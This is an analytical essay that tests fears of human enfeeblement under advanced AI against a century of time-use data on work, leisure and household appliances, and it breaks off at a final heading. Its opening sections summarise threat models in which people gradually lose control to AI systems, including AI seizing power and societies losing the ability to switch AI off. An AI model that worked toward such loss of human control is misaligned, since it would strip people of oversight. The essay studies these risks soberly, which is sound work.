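# What time-use history predicts about human enfeeblement under advanced AI

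## The fear of enfeeblement and what time records can test

Writers on artificial intelligence use "human enfeeblement" to mean the loss of people's ability or will to run their own lives and societies because machines do it for them. The British economist John Maynard Keynes described an early form of this worry in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), an essay from the start of the Great Depression. He expected living standards in the richer countries to rise to between four and eight times their 1930 level within a hundred years, provided there was no great war or population boom. Three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week would then cover the remaining work, which people would keep doing mainly because most of them need some work to be content. After that, humanity would face its "permanent problem" of how to fill its leisure.

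Keynes did not expect the move to a life of leisure to go smoothly. He thought most of the rich of 1930, who already had abundant leisure, had "failed disastrously" at using it. He also quoted the epitaph of an old charwoman who looked forward to a heaven full of psalms in which she would take no part in the singing. Keynes wrote that life would be tolerable only for people who did take part. Time-use researchers now make much the same distinction between active leisure and passive leisure, which takes little effort or skill and is chiefly watching television or video.

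Keynes was hopeful about the long run, and he never suggested that people with free time would lose the ability to govern themselves. Half of his forecast came true. Ramey and Francis (2009) found in *A Century of Work and Leisure* that American productivity had reached 5.6 times its 1930 level, but leisure had hardly grown.

The modern version of the fear adds a loss of control. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) start from business competition, in which companies that keep their human staff lose to those that replace them with AI. Even if society provides for everyone out of work, they expect people to hand over one function after another because it is convenient. The systems would make the world faster and more complicated, and the only practical way to cope would be to hand over more. Machines would eventually do nearly all intellectual work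 and then nearly all physical work. People would have little reason to learn anything difficult, and the know-how that keeps civilisation going would disappear. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to *WALL-E*, the animated film in which robots wait on idle humans aboard a spaceship, and conclude that humanity would no longer be in effective control.

In *If We Succeed* (2022), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, reaches a similar conclusion from a more optimistic assumption, that engineers have built machines that pursue human preferences. People could still become "a race of lotus eaters", weakening as machines take over the management of everything. Well-designed machines might notice this and help less, so that people had to exert themselves. But exertion is tiring, and Russell suspects that designers would make the machines a little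 more helpful than they should be. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he connected this to Keynes. Until now, he said, people have had to get out of bed or starve. In future they will have a choice, and a good outcome will not happen automatically.

Others use the word somewhat differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, defines enfeeblement as a gradual erosion of abilities and agency through countless small decisions to delegate. It also describes a feedback loop in which people who lose judgement lose the ability to notice when the machine's advice is bad. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026), the Berkeley philosopher B. Scot Rousse quotes Russell's image of people as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines" but thinks Russell puts too much weight on lost knowledge. Rousse thinks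 the deeper danger is disengagement, a state in which nothing matters much to people any more.

### Four mechanisms

These writers conflate several claims that could be true or false independently, including claims about passivity, skill loss, reliance and loss of leverage.

Passivity is the closest to what Keynes had in mind. It means that when a machine does a task or speeds it up, people spend the freed hours on undemanding activities and stop taking on difficult things. For example, a family buys a dishwasher and spends the extra half hour watching television. Evidence for passivity would be a rise in passive leisure that matches the fall in chores or paid work, along with a decline in activities like study, sport and volunteering. Evidence against it would be freed hours going to other work, school or childcare. A high level of television watching proves little by itself, since the time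 may have come from reading or conversation rather than from tasks a machine took over.

People can lose a skill, or never learn it, because a machine does the task, even if they gain no leisure. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI heavily, one man described having to stop himself from asking a chatbot for a simple sum. A programmer in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults see their dependence on AI, felt their coding skills fading as they wrote less code and reviewed more of it. Both are impressions, and people can overestimate or underestimate their own abilities. To settle the question, researchers would need to test people without the machine before and after they start using it, and compare them with a group that never used it. Stable scores would count against skill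 loss, and a gain in a more important ability would partly count against it too.

Reliance means that people or societies cannot function if someone withdraws a machine or its supplier fails. For example, a shop whose card terminal is down may turn customers away because nobody is carrying cash, even though the cashier can still add up. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the same thing on a larger scale. Once AI runs inside power grids or the internet, they warn, people may refuse to make the sacrifices needed to keep the ability to switch it off. Outages are the natural test of reliance, because a long stoppage with no workable fallback is evidence for it and a quick return to manual methods is evidence against it.

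Dependence consists of reliance and skill loss, which often occur together but don't have to. Someone who has forgotten long division is in little danger while cheap calculators are everywhere.

Loss of leverage means that other people need you less. Institutions listen to people partly because they depend on their work, taxes, spending or consent. When bus drivers strike, the buses stop and the company negotiates, but a strike would not stop buses that drive themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) applies this reasoning to whole economies, in which people might stay well off while their influence dwindles. Evidence of this loss would be that strikes, purchases and votes no longer change decisions after machines take over the work. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines two useful terms, although he is writing about AI systems that seize power outright. "Incapacitation"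 is losing the capacity to build a good life, and "disenfranchisement" is humanity losing its influence over how civilisation develops. A population could suffer either one without the other.

### How a time diary works

A time diary records everything a person did over one day and how long each activity took. Researchers average thousands of diaries to estimate how a population spends its time. The main American example has run since 2003, and the notes to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) describe the procedure. The Census Bureau takes households that have recently finished the monthly employment survey and randomly picks one person aged 15 or over from each. A Census interviewer phones that person once and goes through the previous day in order, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., asking what they did, for how long, and, for most activities, where and with whom. If two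 things happened at once, the interviewer asks which was the main one. Coders then assign each main activity to a category. About 6,100 people took part in 2025.

The Bureau assigns half of its sample to report on a Saturday or Sunday, because weekends vary a lot, then weights those diaries so they count for roughly two days in seven. The averages cover everyone and every day, including people who did none of the activity. That is why Americans aged 15 and over averaged only 3.0 hours of work a day in 2025, while full-time workers averaged 8.5 hours on the weekdays they worked.

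The main strength of time diaries is that the recorded activities must add up to 24 hours. Someone who exaggerates their working hours in a diary must also record less sleep or television, which is harder than giving an interviewer an inflated round number.

However, each person in the survey reports on a single day, once, so it cannot follow anyone from before a machine arrived to after. It can compare the averages of different groups in different years, but researchers have to work out the causes by other means. The 2025 results also lack diaries for 30 September to 11 November, because a government shutdown halted the interviews.

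Time-use surveys mostly miss simultaneous activities unless interviewers ask about them. Drago and Stewart (2010), in *Time-use surveys*, compared the side activities that people happened to mention to American Time Use Survey interviewers in 2006 with those reported in a smaller 1998–99 survey, whose interviewers asked, "What else were you doing?" Respondents volunteered an average of 0.45 side activities a day, compared with 8.74 when asked. Differences between the two samples in education, employment, children and interviewers' experience did not explain the gap.

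Television is one of the most common of these side activities. Drago and Stewart describe a Norwegian survey in which people listed only their main activities on one day and added side activities on the next. On the second day, mothers reported 87 minutes of television as a side activity. On the first day, they reported only six more minutes of television as a main activity than on the second. Most background viewing therefore went unrecorded when people listed only main activities, and phone use during dinner presumably would too. Childcare is the exception in the American survey, because interviewers ask separately about having a child under 13 in one's care while doing something else.

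Diaries also record effort and skill poorly. An hour of laundry is entered as an hour whether the person scrubs by hand or loads a machine. Ramey and Francis concede that appliances may have made housework much less physically demanding without saving much time, and that their estimates do not measure this. The change is even harder to detect for the programmer who moved from writing code to reviewing it. Diary coders would enter both days as work, with the same number of hours, so the change that worried the programmer would not appear in the data.

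### The time budget

A week has 168 hours, and economists divide all of them among a few uses:

168 = market work + home production + schooling + personal care + leisure

Market work is work people do for pay or in a family business. Home production is unpaid work that a household could hire someone to do, such as cooking, cleaning and much childcare. The economist Margaret Reid proposed this test in 1934. Personal care covers sleeping, washing and, in most accounts, eating. Leisure is everything else. Grouped this way and multiplied by seven, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2025 daily averages give the following week for Americans aged 15 and over.

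| Use of time | What it includes | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| Market work | paid work, job search, commuting | 23.2 |
| Home production | housework, shopping and services, care of other people | 23.2 |
| Schooling | classes, homework | 3.1 |
| Personal care | sleep, washing and dressing, eating and drinking | 77.1 |
| Leisure | everything else, including religious and voluntary activities | 41.4 |

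Ramey and Francis use a similar budget for the whole twentieth century. They set personal care at 77 hours a week, almost exactly the figure in the 2025 diaries. They subtract this and the other uses of time from the total and call the rest leisure, so any error in those estimates causes an equal and opposite error in leisure.

The borders between categories are debatable too. To help place them, Ramey and Francis used a 1985 survey in which people rated their enjoyment of activities from zero to ten. Work scored 7.0. Laundry scored 4.8, and they counted it as home production. Playing with children scored 8.8, and they counted it as leisure, but they kept other childcare in home production. The table above counts all childcare as home production. Economists who classify such activities differently can find noticeably different trends in leisure from much the same diaries.

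Because the total never changes, gains and losses across the five uses must cancel out. An hour that a machine saves must go somewhere, but it may go back into the category it came from. Suppose a washing machine cuts a family's weekly laundry from eight hours to three, and the family then washes everything twice as often. Laundry rises to six hours, so a diary survey would find home production down by only two hours, even though the machine freed five. The totals show the net change, not where any particular hour went, and an average can stay the same while one group's hours fall and another's rise.

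### From freed hours to lost control

The argument that convenience leads to helplessness depends on four linked claims: machines free up hours, people put those hours to some use, that use changes their abilities, and the changes in ability change who is in control.

Time records can directly test the first two claims. Diaries can show whether people spend less time on a task after a machine arrives, though researchers need a comparison with people who lack the machine to attribute the change to it. Diaries can also show which activities grew in the meantime. They offer at best hints about the third claim, because learning the piano and watching a film may both be recorded as an hour of leisure. Testing that claim requires some measure of strength, knowledge or unaided performance. The fourth claim is about institutions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways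 AI could end or permanently diminish human civilisation, describes how gradual delegation could lead to a loss of influence, but adds that dependence does not necessarily have that result.

The case for passivity is the most vulnerable to a break in the chain, because it needs every link to hold before it can threaten anyone's control. If freed hours mostly turn into other work, people may be tired or bored, but machines have not made them idle. The other mechanisms can start at a later link. The programmer's skills can fade in a job that takes as many hours as ever, and bus drivers can keep all their skill and still lose their bargaining power when the company buys self-driving buses.

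## Where a century of freed hours went

Americans produced about nine times as much per hour of work in 2005 as in 1900. If spare time reliably turns into idleness, growth on that scale should have greatly changed how people spend the week. Ramey and Francis compiled a continuous account of time use over that period. They took market work from national estimates of total hours, which include unpaid work on family farms, and from later household surveys. They took study hours from school records and home production from diary studies going back to 1912. Leisure is again the time left over, here after commuting is also subtracted as a separate item.

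Workers averaged 53 hours a week in 1900 and fewer than 38 in 2005, a drop of almost 16 hours. Yet average weekly leisure among people aged 14 and over rose by less than four hours, from 36.9 to 40.6.

Only about half of people aged 14 and over had jobs in 1900, so a 16-hour cut for each worker averages about eight hours per person. The share of people with jobs then rose, mainly because women entered paid work. This offset roughly three and a half of those hours, leaving a net fall of 4.7 hours per person. (The fall is between five and six hours if we include children aged 10 to 13, of whom 13 percent had jobs in 1900.) Extra schooling took up 1.9 of the 4.7 hours. Home production fell by only about half an hour, even though electric appliances had spread through American homes, and commuting fell by a little less.

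The average hides very different trends across age groups. The table gives Ramey and Francis's estimates of weekly leisure hours in 1900 and 2005. They chart leisure for men and women aged 25 to 54 but don't print the numbers, so those two entries come from applying their formula to their other figures.

| Group | Market work | Schooling | Home production | Leisure | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
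| Ages 14–17 | 20.7 → 2.9 | 6.3 → 24.0 | 12.3 → 7.5 | 49.0 → 54.0 | school replaced jobs |
| Ages 18–24 | 29.4 → 20.9 | 0.9 → 8.1 | 20.1 → 16.5 | 37.6 → 42.6 | college replaced some work |
| Men 25–54 | 49.4 → 36.8 | not counted | 3.7 → 17.3 | 33 → 33 | housework and childcare replaced paid hours |
| Women 25–54 | 7.9 → 26.1 | not counted | 50.4 → 31.1 | 32 → 31 | paid hours replaced housework |
| Ages 55–64 | 26.8 → 23.1 | not counted | 24.2 → 24.1 | 37.4 → 41.5 | somewhat more leisure |
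| Ages 65 and over | 19.3 → 4.2 | not counted | 21.8 → 24.7 | 47.9 → 61.7 | retirement |
| Everyone 14 and over | 27.7 → 23.0 | 0.8 → 2.7 | 22.8 → 22.2 | 36.9 → 40.6 | |

Teenagers replaced paid work with school almost hour for hour. Among people aged 25 to 54, men's paid hours fell by about 13 a week and their home production rose by about 14, while women's paid hours rose and their home production fell. Only people aged 65 and over gained much leisure, about 14 hours a week, and they did so by leaving work altogether.

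Americans between 25 and 54 had about as much leisure in 2005 as in 1900, 32.2 hours a week compared with 32.5, despite a century of new machinery. This is awkward for the passivity story, whose supporters would expect each hour saved by a machine to become close to an hour of rest, at least on average and in the long run. Leisure did rise to 37.1 hours by 1980, so people took some of the gains as free time for a while, but they then gave it up even as productivity kept rising.

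Economists usually explain this by two opposing effects of higher pay. A richer person can afford to work less, which is the income effect. But an hour off also costs more in lost wages, which encourages people to work more. This is the substitution effect. Keynes assumed the income effect would be stronger. Ramey and Francis conclude that the two have roughly cancelled out, since leisure grew by about 10 percent over the century and pay by about 820 percent. They admit that this does not explain the growth of schooling or the length of retirement.

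### Longer lives

Lifetime leisure grew much faster than weekly leisure. Someone born in 1890 who survived to 14 could expect to live another 47 years and average 39.3 hours of leisure a week. For someone born in 2000, the figures are 63.6 years and 43.1 hours. Expected leisure after age 14 therefore rose from about 96,000 hours to 143,000, an increase of almost half.

Ramey and Francis attribute virtually all of this gain to extra years of life, but their numbers support a slightly weaker claim. Remaining years rose by 35 percent and weekly leisure by 10 percent, so longer lives alone would have produced about three quarters of the gain. Leisure's share of all hours lived after age 14, including sleep, rose only from 24 to 26 percent. Longer lives did not raise this share further because many of the added years fell in middle age, when people have the least free time.

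The figures for younger generations are partly projections. Ramey and Francis assume that people at each age will continue to have as much leisure as that age group had in 2005, so the projections don't account for any cut in working hours that AI might bring.

### How firm the early numbers are

Nobody ran a national diary survey in 1900. Ramey and Francis had 18 studies of housewives from the 1920s to the 1950s, which agree fairly well, but only a few isolated samples of employed women and no diary studies of people over 65 from before 1975. Some of their estimates are educated guesses. For example, 29 percent of girls aged 14 to 17 were neither in school nor employed in 1900, and Ramey and Francis assume that these girls did 43 hours of housework a week, the same as slightly older single women.

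They also tested how far off their estimates could be. Five deliberately extreme assumptions that add to work hours in 1900 to 1920 lower weekly leisure in those years by three hours. Extreme assumptions in the other direction raise it by at least two. The century's gain in weekly leisure could therefore be nearly seven hours or less than two, and neither is close to the leisure Keynes expected. Some of the time counted as leisure in 1900 was spent sick in bed, but correcting for that would add at most an hour or so to the weekly gain for people under 65 and two hours for those over 65.

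Some older estimates are far larger. The economic historian Robert Fogel calculated that the average male head of household had 1.8 hours of leisure a day in 1880 and 5.8 in 1995, a gain of 28 hours a week, according to a survey by Robert Whaples of Wake Forest University. Ramey and Francis think two assumptions explain most of the difference. Fogel based working time in 1880 on the official schedules of factories, which ran longer than most other workplaces. He also assumed that men did two hours of chores a day in both years, whereas the diary evidence suggests that employed men did about three hours a week in 1900 and 16 in 2005. If chores did increase that much, holding them constant counts the increase as leisure.

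### Why another count finds more leisure

The more serious challenge comes from economists who used many of the same diaries. In *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, Aguiar and Hurst (2007) linked five national surveys from 1965 to 2003 and found that men had gained six to nine hours of leisure a week and women four to eight, depending on how leisure was defined. In the 2006 working paper, they compared the gain to an extra five to ten weeks of holiday a year. Men gained leisure by doing less paid work. Women added five hours of paid work a week but cut home production by about 11.

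Part of the disagreement is about when to start counting. Aguiar and Hurst begin in 1965 because that is the year of the first large, nationally representative American diary survey with surviving individual records. That year is also close to a low point in leisure. In Ramey and Francis's series, average leisure for people aged 14 and over was 41.6 hours a week in 1940, 39.8 in 1960 and 44.3 in 1980. A count that begins in the 1960s therefore includes the rise but not the earlier fall. The two teams agree quite well about timing. *The Increase in Leisure Inequality*, a follow-up paper by Aguiar and Hurst (2008), found that almost all the gain since 1965 came before 1985, and that leisure was then flat for men and falling for women.

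Children complicate the comparison too. In the working-paper version of *A Century of Work and Leisure*, Ramey and Francis (2006) averaged over the whole population, including babies. According to *Where Did All the Leisure Go?*, the NBER's summary of the paper, they did this because children were important workers on family farms early in the century, so a count that starts at 16 leaves out much of the labour that later disappeared.

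Aguiar and Hurst objected that children have far more free time than adults and had become a smaller share of the population. In a country where adults had 35 hours of leisure and children 55, a fall in children's share of the population from 35 to 25 percent would lower average leisure from 42 hours to 40, even though neither group had less leisure than before.

The main result of Ramey and Francis's paper changed between its two versions. In the 2006 draft, they reported that leisure per head was about the same as in 1900, home production was slightly higher, and schooling had offset 70 percent of the fall in working hours. In the version published in 2009, which averages over people aged 14 and up, leisure rose by about four hours, home production fell slightly, and schooling offset only about 40 percent of the fall in work. Readers who have seen the claim that Americans gained no leisure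 in the twentieth century are probably remembering the earlier draft.

Researchers disagreed most sharply over how to define leisure. Aguiar and Hurst used four measures. The narrowest covers socialising, entertainment, sport, television, gardening, pets and similar pastimes. The second adds sleeping, eating and personal care, the third adds childcare, and the broadest includes everything except market work and home production. In *How Much has Leisure Really Increased Since 1965?*, Ramey (2007) checked their computer code and found that some activities had changed category between surveys.

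Lunch was the biggest problem. In the 1965 data, meals and breaks at work counted as work and averaged 2.3 hours a week. In the 2003 data, a lunch break counted as eating, which three of the four measures treat as leisure. A worker whose lunch habits hadn't changed would appear to have gained free time. With meals and breaks removed from both years, market work fell by 2.2 hours a week instead of 4.5.

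The 2003 survey also combined yard work, such as raking leaves and cleaning pools, with gardening, so the time Aguiar and Hurst recorded for gardens and pets rose from 0.6 hours a week in 1993 to 1.7 in 2003.

How to classify childcare is more a matter of judgement than of error. Aguiar and Hurst counted all of it as leisure in their two broadest measures, partly because parents say they enjoy time with their children. Ramey, as in her paper with Francis, counted play as leisure and basic care as home production. After all of these changes, men's gain in leisure since 1965 shrinks to between one and four hours a week and women's to between three and five.

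Aguiar and Hurst's 2008 paper also narrowed the gap with Ramey's estimates. It left gardening, pets and childcare out of its main measure and found a gain of five hours for men and three for women. Ramey's corrected version of nearly the same measure gives 1.4 hours for men and 2.7 for women, so the two almost agree about women. The remaining difference for men is close to the 3.3 hours a week that men spent on meals and breaks at work in 1965. Ramey's treatment of those hours is better, because a comparison over time has to classify lunch the same way throughout. A third team, Almudena Sevilla, Jose Gimenez-Nadal and Jonathan Gershuny, found 5.3 hours for men and 3.6 for women, according to Demo Memo's *The Leisure Time Paradox* (2012), a blog post about their study. They also argued that the quality of leisure had declined.

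Some of the disagreement about people aged 25 to 54 remains because the teams measure paid work differently. Ramey and Francis use a household employment survey, in which people report their hours, and find that paid work for this age group rose from 27 hours in 1960 to 31 in 2005. In the diaries, paid work for adults up to 65 fell slightly. Aguiar and Hurst also hold the mix of ages, education levels and families constant. That makes sense for asking how similar people's lives changed, but it produces a bigger gain in leisure than the population as a whole experienced, because Americans became much better educated over those years and educated people came to have less leisure.

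The dispute matters less to the fear of enfeeblement than its intensity suggests. Even nine hours is about 5 percent of the week, and the more careful estimates are closer to three hours. Leisure also did not grow after 1985, as computers spread through American offices.

### Who gained the free time

The average gain was small partly because some people gained a lot of leisure and others lost some. In 1965, men with college degrees and men with only a high-school diploma had nearly the same leisure, about 101 to 102 hours a week on Aguiar and Hurst's 2008 measure, which includes sleep and meals. Men who had not finished high school had about two hours more. By 2003–2005, male college graduates had fewer than 100 hours, high-school graduates had 108, and men without a high-school diploma had 113.

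Almost all of that divergence among men came after 1985. Between 1985 and 2005, men without a diploma gained eight hours a week and college graduates lost six. The gap among women opened earlier and was smaller. Between 1965 and 2003, women with a high-school diploma gained 4.8 hours a week and college graduates lost 0.2.

Changes in who goes to college could produce a false gap, since the group without a degree now contains fewer people who would do well in school. Aguiar and Hurst checked this by comparing the most and least educated men, because the sizes of those groups had barely changed. College graduates were roughly 30 percent of men in both 1985 and 2003–2005, and men without a high school diploma were 12 or 13 percent. The gap between the two groups still widened. It also remains after Ramey's corrections, under which male dropouts gained about seven hours between 1965 and 2003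 and male college graduates lost about four.

Less-educated men had more leisure than better-educated men partly because fewer of them had jobs, and it would be strange to count unemployment as a benefit. Among men with no schooling beyond high school, the share with a job fell from 89 to 83 percent between 1985 and 2003–2005, compared with a fall from 94 to 92 percent for men with more education. Aguiar and Hurst estimate that differences in employment explain about 30 percent of the leisure gap in 2003–2005 and less than half of its growth since 1985. The rest is a gap between men with the same employment status. Less-educated men had four more hours of leisure than better-educated men among those with jobs, and ten more among those without. Better-educated men did more housework, childcare, and religious and civic activity, and those without jobs spent more time looking for work.

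This is the opposite of the world that worried Keynes, in which the rich had too much time and did little with it. By 2005 the free time was going to people whose pay had stagnated relative to everyone else's. It also complicates the economists' account of why hours change. Aguiar and Hurst note in the working-paper version of their study that rising incomes seem to bring more leisure over time, but in recent surveys people with higher incomes have less of it.

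### Shorter hours in Europe

The United States may be a poor guide to what other countries do with the time that machines save. Annual working hours in industrialised countries fell from over 3,000 in 1870 to between 1,350 and 1,900 in 2000, according to the summary in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025). Like the American working week, these figures are per worker and so exaggerate the growth in leisure, but the differences between countries are still large.

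Huberman and Minns (2005), in *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds*, compared European countries with Australia, Canada and the United States over those 130 years. Europeans worked more hours a year at first, but their hours fell by 0.53 percent annually, compared with 0.36 percent in the other three countries. The two groups worked equal hours in the mid-1970s, and Europeans have worked less since. According to figures Whaples cites, annual hours per employee fell between 1950 and 1979 by about 11 percent in the United States and about 22 percent across twelve Western European countries.

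Europeans have taken much of their time as whole days off. By 1900 they had more than twice as many holidays as workers in the other three countries, partly because Catholic countries had turned religious festivals into secular ones. In 2000, Germans' extra vacation days accounted for 45 percent of the difference in annual working time between Germany and the United States. Shorter weeks accounted for about 5 percent, and the rest came from differences in how many people had jobs.

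Huberman and Minns trace Europe's shorter hours to before the First World War, when unions were weak and welfare states barely existed. They agree that unions and wage inequality matter, but the difference predates the higher taxes and stronger unions commonly used to explain it. The American working year around 1910, when income per head reached $5,000, was 30 percent longer than France's in 1950, at the same income. Huberman and Minns speculate that cheap, short journeys to work in thinly populated countries made it easier to work more days, and that institutions later reinforced the habit.

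One of their examples is from the early 1990s, when Volkswagen in Germany and Bell Canada both tried to avoid layoffs by having everyone work less. The German scheme succeeded, but Bell Canada abandoned its version within a year. Canada's unemployment insurance had long excluded workers on reduced hours.

Huberman and Minns conclude that policies which shorten hours in one country may not work in another. Henning (2019), in *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, disputes their method and uses New Zealand's history to argue against their conclusion. The historical pattern is better established than its explanation. Rich countries with similar machines ended up with very different amounts of free time, so technology alone did not determine where the saved hours went. If free time by itself made people passive or helpless, the damage should be more visible in Germany than in the United States.

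Shorter paid hours did not always mean less work in Europe either. Diary figures that Whaples reproduces show Danish men's market work falling from 41.7 hours a week in 1964 to 33.4 in 1987, while their housework rose from 3.7 hours to 12.8, so their total work increased slightly. The compilers warned that the international comparison required a good deal of guesswork, but American men made the same shift from market work to housework.

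### Work and leisure in 2025

The latest American figures suggest that the long stability has continued. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey for 2025, market work and home production together averaged 46.5 hours a week, about 45.6 for men and 47.3 for women. Men still did more market work than women (26.7 hours against 19.9) and less home production (18.8 against 27.4).

The survey's 41.4 hours of leisure in 2025 compare with Ramey and Francis's 40.6 for 2005. The 2025 figure would be somewhat higher on their definition, which counts gardening, pet care and playing with children as leisure. The population has also aged, which raises average leisure even if nobody's habits change.

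The Bureau's category of leisure and sports is narrower and leaves out religious activities, volunteering and phone calls. It averaged 36 hours a week in 2025, half of it spent watching television. Men averaged 39 hours and women 33. People aged 35 to 44 had the least, about 27 hours a week, and those aged 75 and over had nearly twice as much.

The Bureau lost six weeks of diaries to the government shutdown, so it gave extra weight to those from 12 November to 30 December to represent the whole final quarter. The averages for October leave out any federal employees who were at home without work that month. The Bureau says it cannot measure the effect, although time use in past surveys has varied little with the seasons.

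## Why labour-saving machines often produced more work

To see how the income and substitution effects of higher pay could roughly cancel out, as they may have in America, suppose someone earns $10 an hour and has 100 hours a week to divide between a job and free time.

Potential income is what a person would earn by working all 100 hours. The two effects cancel exactly if the person always spends the same share of it on free time. At $10 an hour, potential income is $1,000, and 40 percent of that is $400, or 40 hours of free time. At $20 an hour, potential income is $2,000, and 40 percent of that is $800, which is still 40 hours.

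Many economists build this cancellation into their growth models. Ramey and Francis quote the economist Edward Prescott, who wrote in 1986 that leisure per person had shown almost no trend while wages rose steadily. Aguiar and Hurst object that the evidence was about paid work. Paid hours per adult can stay flat while housework shrinks and leisure grows, so economists also need to know how machines affect housework.

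### When goods can replace time

In the working-paper version of their study, Aguiar and Hurst draw on the economist Gary Becker's 1965 description of households as small factories, in which families combine goods they buy with their own time to make the things they enjoy. A meal takes ingredients and time to cook and eat, and watching a match takes a television and an evening. A family can buy a microwave or a takeaway to shorten the cooking, but it can't buy much that shortens the match. Aguiar and Hurst suggest that leisure could be defined as activity in which money is a poor replacement for time.

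Their model has two products. Home output, such as meals and clean clothes, takes both goods and time. Leisure takes only time. The family spends a fixed share of its potential income on each, so leisure never changes, as in the example above. The question is how the family splits its remaining hours between paid work, which buys the goods, and home production. The model's solution comes down to one ratio:

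paid hours ÷ home-production hours = w^(σ − 1)

Here w is the hourly wage, measured in the goods it buys, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily goods can replace time. Goods replace time easily when σ is above 1, but the two mostly have to be used together when it is below 1.

In one example, a family spends 40 of its 100 hours on leisure and starts with a wage of 1, at which the other 60 hours split evenly. The wage then rises to 4. The model measures wages in goods, so the result is the same whether pay quadruples or goods fall to a quarter of their price.

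| | Paid work | Home production | Leisure | Home output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 30 | 40 | 1 |
| After, if goods replace time easily (σ = 2) | 48 | 12 | 40 | 2.5 times as much |
| After, if goods and time go together (σ = 0.5) | 20 | 40 | 40 | 1.8 times as much |

When σ is 1, cheaper goods leave the family's hours unchanged. When σ is 2, the family uses them to replace some of its housework and does more paid work. When σ is 0.5, the family does ten more hours of housework, because it wants more home output and each extra unit still takes someone's time. The model can't show whether people will want more leisure, since Aguiar and Hurst fix that by assumption. It does show that cheaper machines can lengthen or shorten housework without any change in tastes.

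### More washing, fewer servants

Housework is the best-studied case of machines changing work that has no set hours. In *Time Spent in Housework* (Scientific American, 1974), the sociologist Joann Vanek reported that American women without paid jobs spent as much time on housework as such women had 50 years earlier, though women with paid jobs spent less time on it than those without.

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan gave the best-known explanation in her book *More Work for Mother* (1983) and in Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?* The early time studies were small and defined housework differently, but they fairly consistently found that full-time housewives worked 50 to 60 hours a week at home. Half a century later, when nearly every appliance had an electric motor, the figure was still 50 to 60 hours. Housewives with full-time jobs did about 35 hours a week of housework.

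Laundry shows how this could happen. The average housewife spent 5.8 hours a week on it in 1925 and 6.2 hours in 1964. Over that period, men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt needed washing and ironing. Housewives began changing both sheets each week instead of moving the top one to the bottom. Teenagers started changing their underwear daily instead of every weekend. When no-iron fabrics arrived in the early 1960s, families started washing clothes at home that they had previously sent to the cleaner. Cowan estimates that by the 1980s a housewife washed about ten times as much laundry by weight as her mother had.

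Floor cleaning followed the same pattern. Families used to haul their rugs outside and beat them twice a year. With a vacuum cleaner they cleaned them every week, and some every day, in houses that were often bigger than their parents'. Cooking had changed earlier, according to Cowan's book. A cast-iron stove could boil, simmer and bake at once, so meals of several dishes replaced the single pot of stew.

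Cowan attributes the extra work partly to higher standards and partly to machines moving work from paid workers to the housewife. The number of domestic servants fell from 1.85 million in 1910 to 1.41 million in 1920 while the number of households grew, so the number of servants per thousand households fell from about 91 to 58. Immigration laws in the 1920s then cut off the main supply of servants. General Electric advertised its vacuum cleaner in 1918 as better than a maid because it would not quit, get drunk or ask for a raise. In homes that had employed a maid, the wife now did the cleaning herself, so her hours rose even if the household's total fell.

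Commercial laundries also declined. By the 1920s nearly every urban neighbourhood had one, and some quite poor families paid a laundress. But a washing machine was a single expense and the housewife's labour was free, so families brought the washing home. Cars also shifted work to housewives, as grocers, bakers and doctors stopped coming to the house and women drove to them instead. One time-study expert whom Cowan quotes estimated in 1974 that women spent about a full working day each week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s.

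Cowan thinks appliances removed most of the drudgery of housework, though not at first. One early home economist strapped a metabolism-measuring device to a student's back and found that vacuuming a sample carpet took more energy than sweeping it with a stiff broom. Later machines took less effort, which made it physically possible for women to do a full-time job and then several hours of chores. Cowan also gives medicine a large share of the credit for making this possible. Before vaccines and antibiotics, a child with measles could need a month of nursing and one with pneumonia six months, so a mother's full-time job could endanger her family.

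### The case that appliances freed women

Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu (2005), in *Engines of Liberation*, give appliances a much larger role. They start from the economic historian Stanley Lebergott's estimate that the average household spent 58 hours a week on cooking, laundry and cleaning in 1900 and 18 in 1975. In 1890, three quarters of houses had no running water, and the average household carried about 9,000 gallons of water and seven tons of coal a year.

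A test of 12 farm wives in 1945–46 provides direct evidence on one task, laundry. The published report described one of them, a Mrs Verett, in detail. Without electricity, she took about four hours to wash a 38-pound load and another four and a half to iron it. With an electric washer, dryer and iron and a water heater, washing took 41 minutes and ironing an hour and three quarters. She also walked about 670 feet instead of 6,300.

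This is a saving of about 70 percent, but a family that washed three and a half times as much would lose all of it. Cowan's estimate of the growth in laundry is well above that. The test fits both accounts because it measures the time per load, and they disagree about the number of loads.

Greenwood and colleagues then modelled the whole economy to estimate how much of the rise in married women's employment, from about 5 percent in 1900 to about 50 percent in 1980, appliances could explain. In the model, each household decides when to buy the new machines and whether the wife takes a job. The price of the machines falls by 8.3 percent a year, and women's pay rises from 48 to 59 percent of men's. Together these changes raise the share of wives with jobs from zero to 51 percent.

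Appliances alone produce 28 of those 51 points, and better relative pay alone produces 10. The other 13 require both, because a woman with 58 hours of chores can't take a 40-hour job even at a good wage. Higher pay for everyone has no effect in the model, since the income and substitution effects cancel.

However, Greenwood and colleagues assume the size of the time saving in their simulation. They set housework at 58 hours a week for families without the machines and 18 for families with them, then calculate how women would respond. They show that appliances could have caused a large part of the rise in employment if they really saved 40 hours a week.

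Greenwood and colleagues also tried a version in which families could buy any amount of appliances and do any amount of housework. Cheaper appliances then reduce housework only if goods replace time easily, the same condition as in Aguiar and Hurst's model. They used a σ of about 1.5, between two published estimates of 1.23 and 2.45, and appliances then accounted for about half the rise in employment. They warn that both estimates come from short-run ups and downs in the economy, which may be a poor guide to changes over 80 years.

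### What the evidence supports

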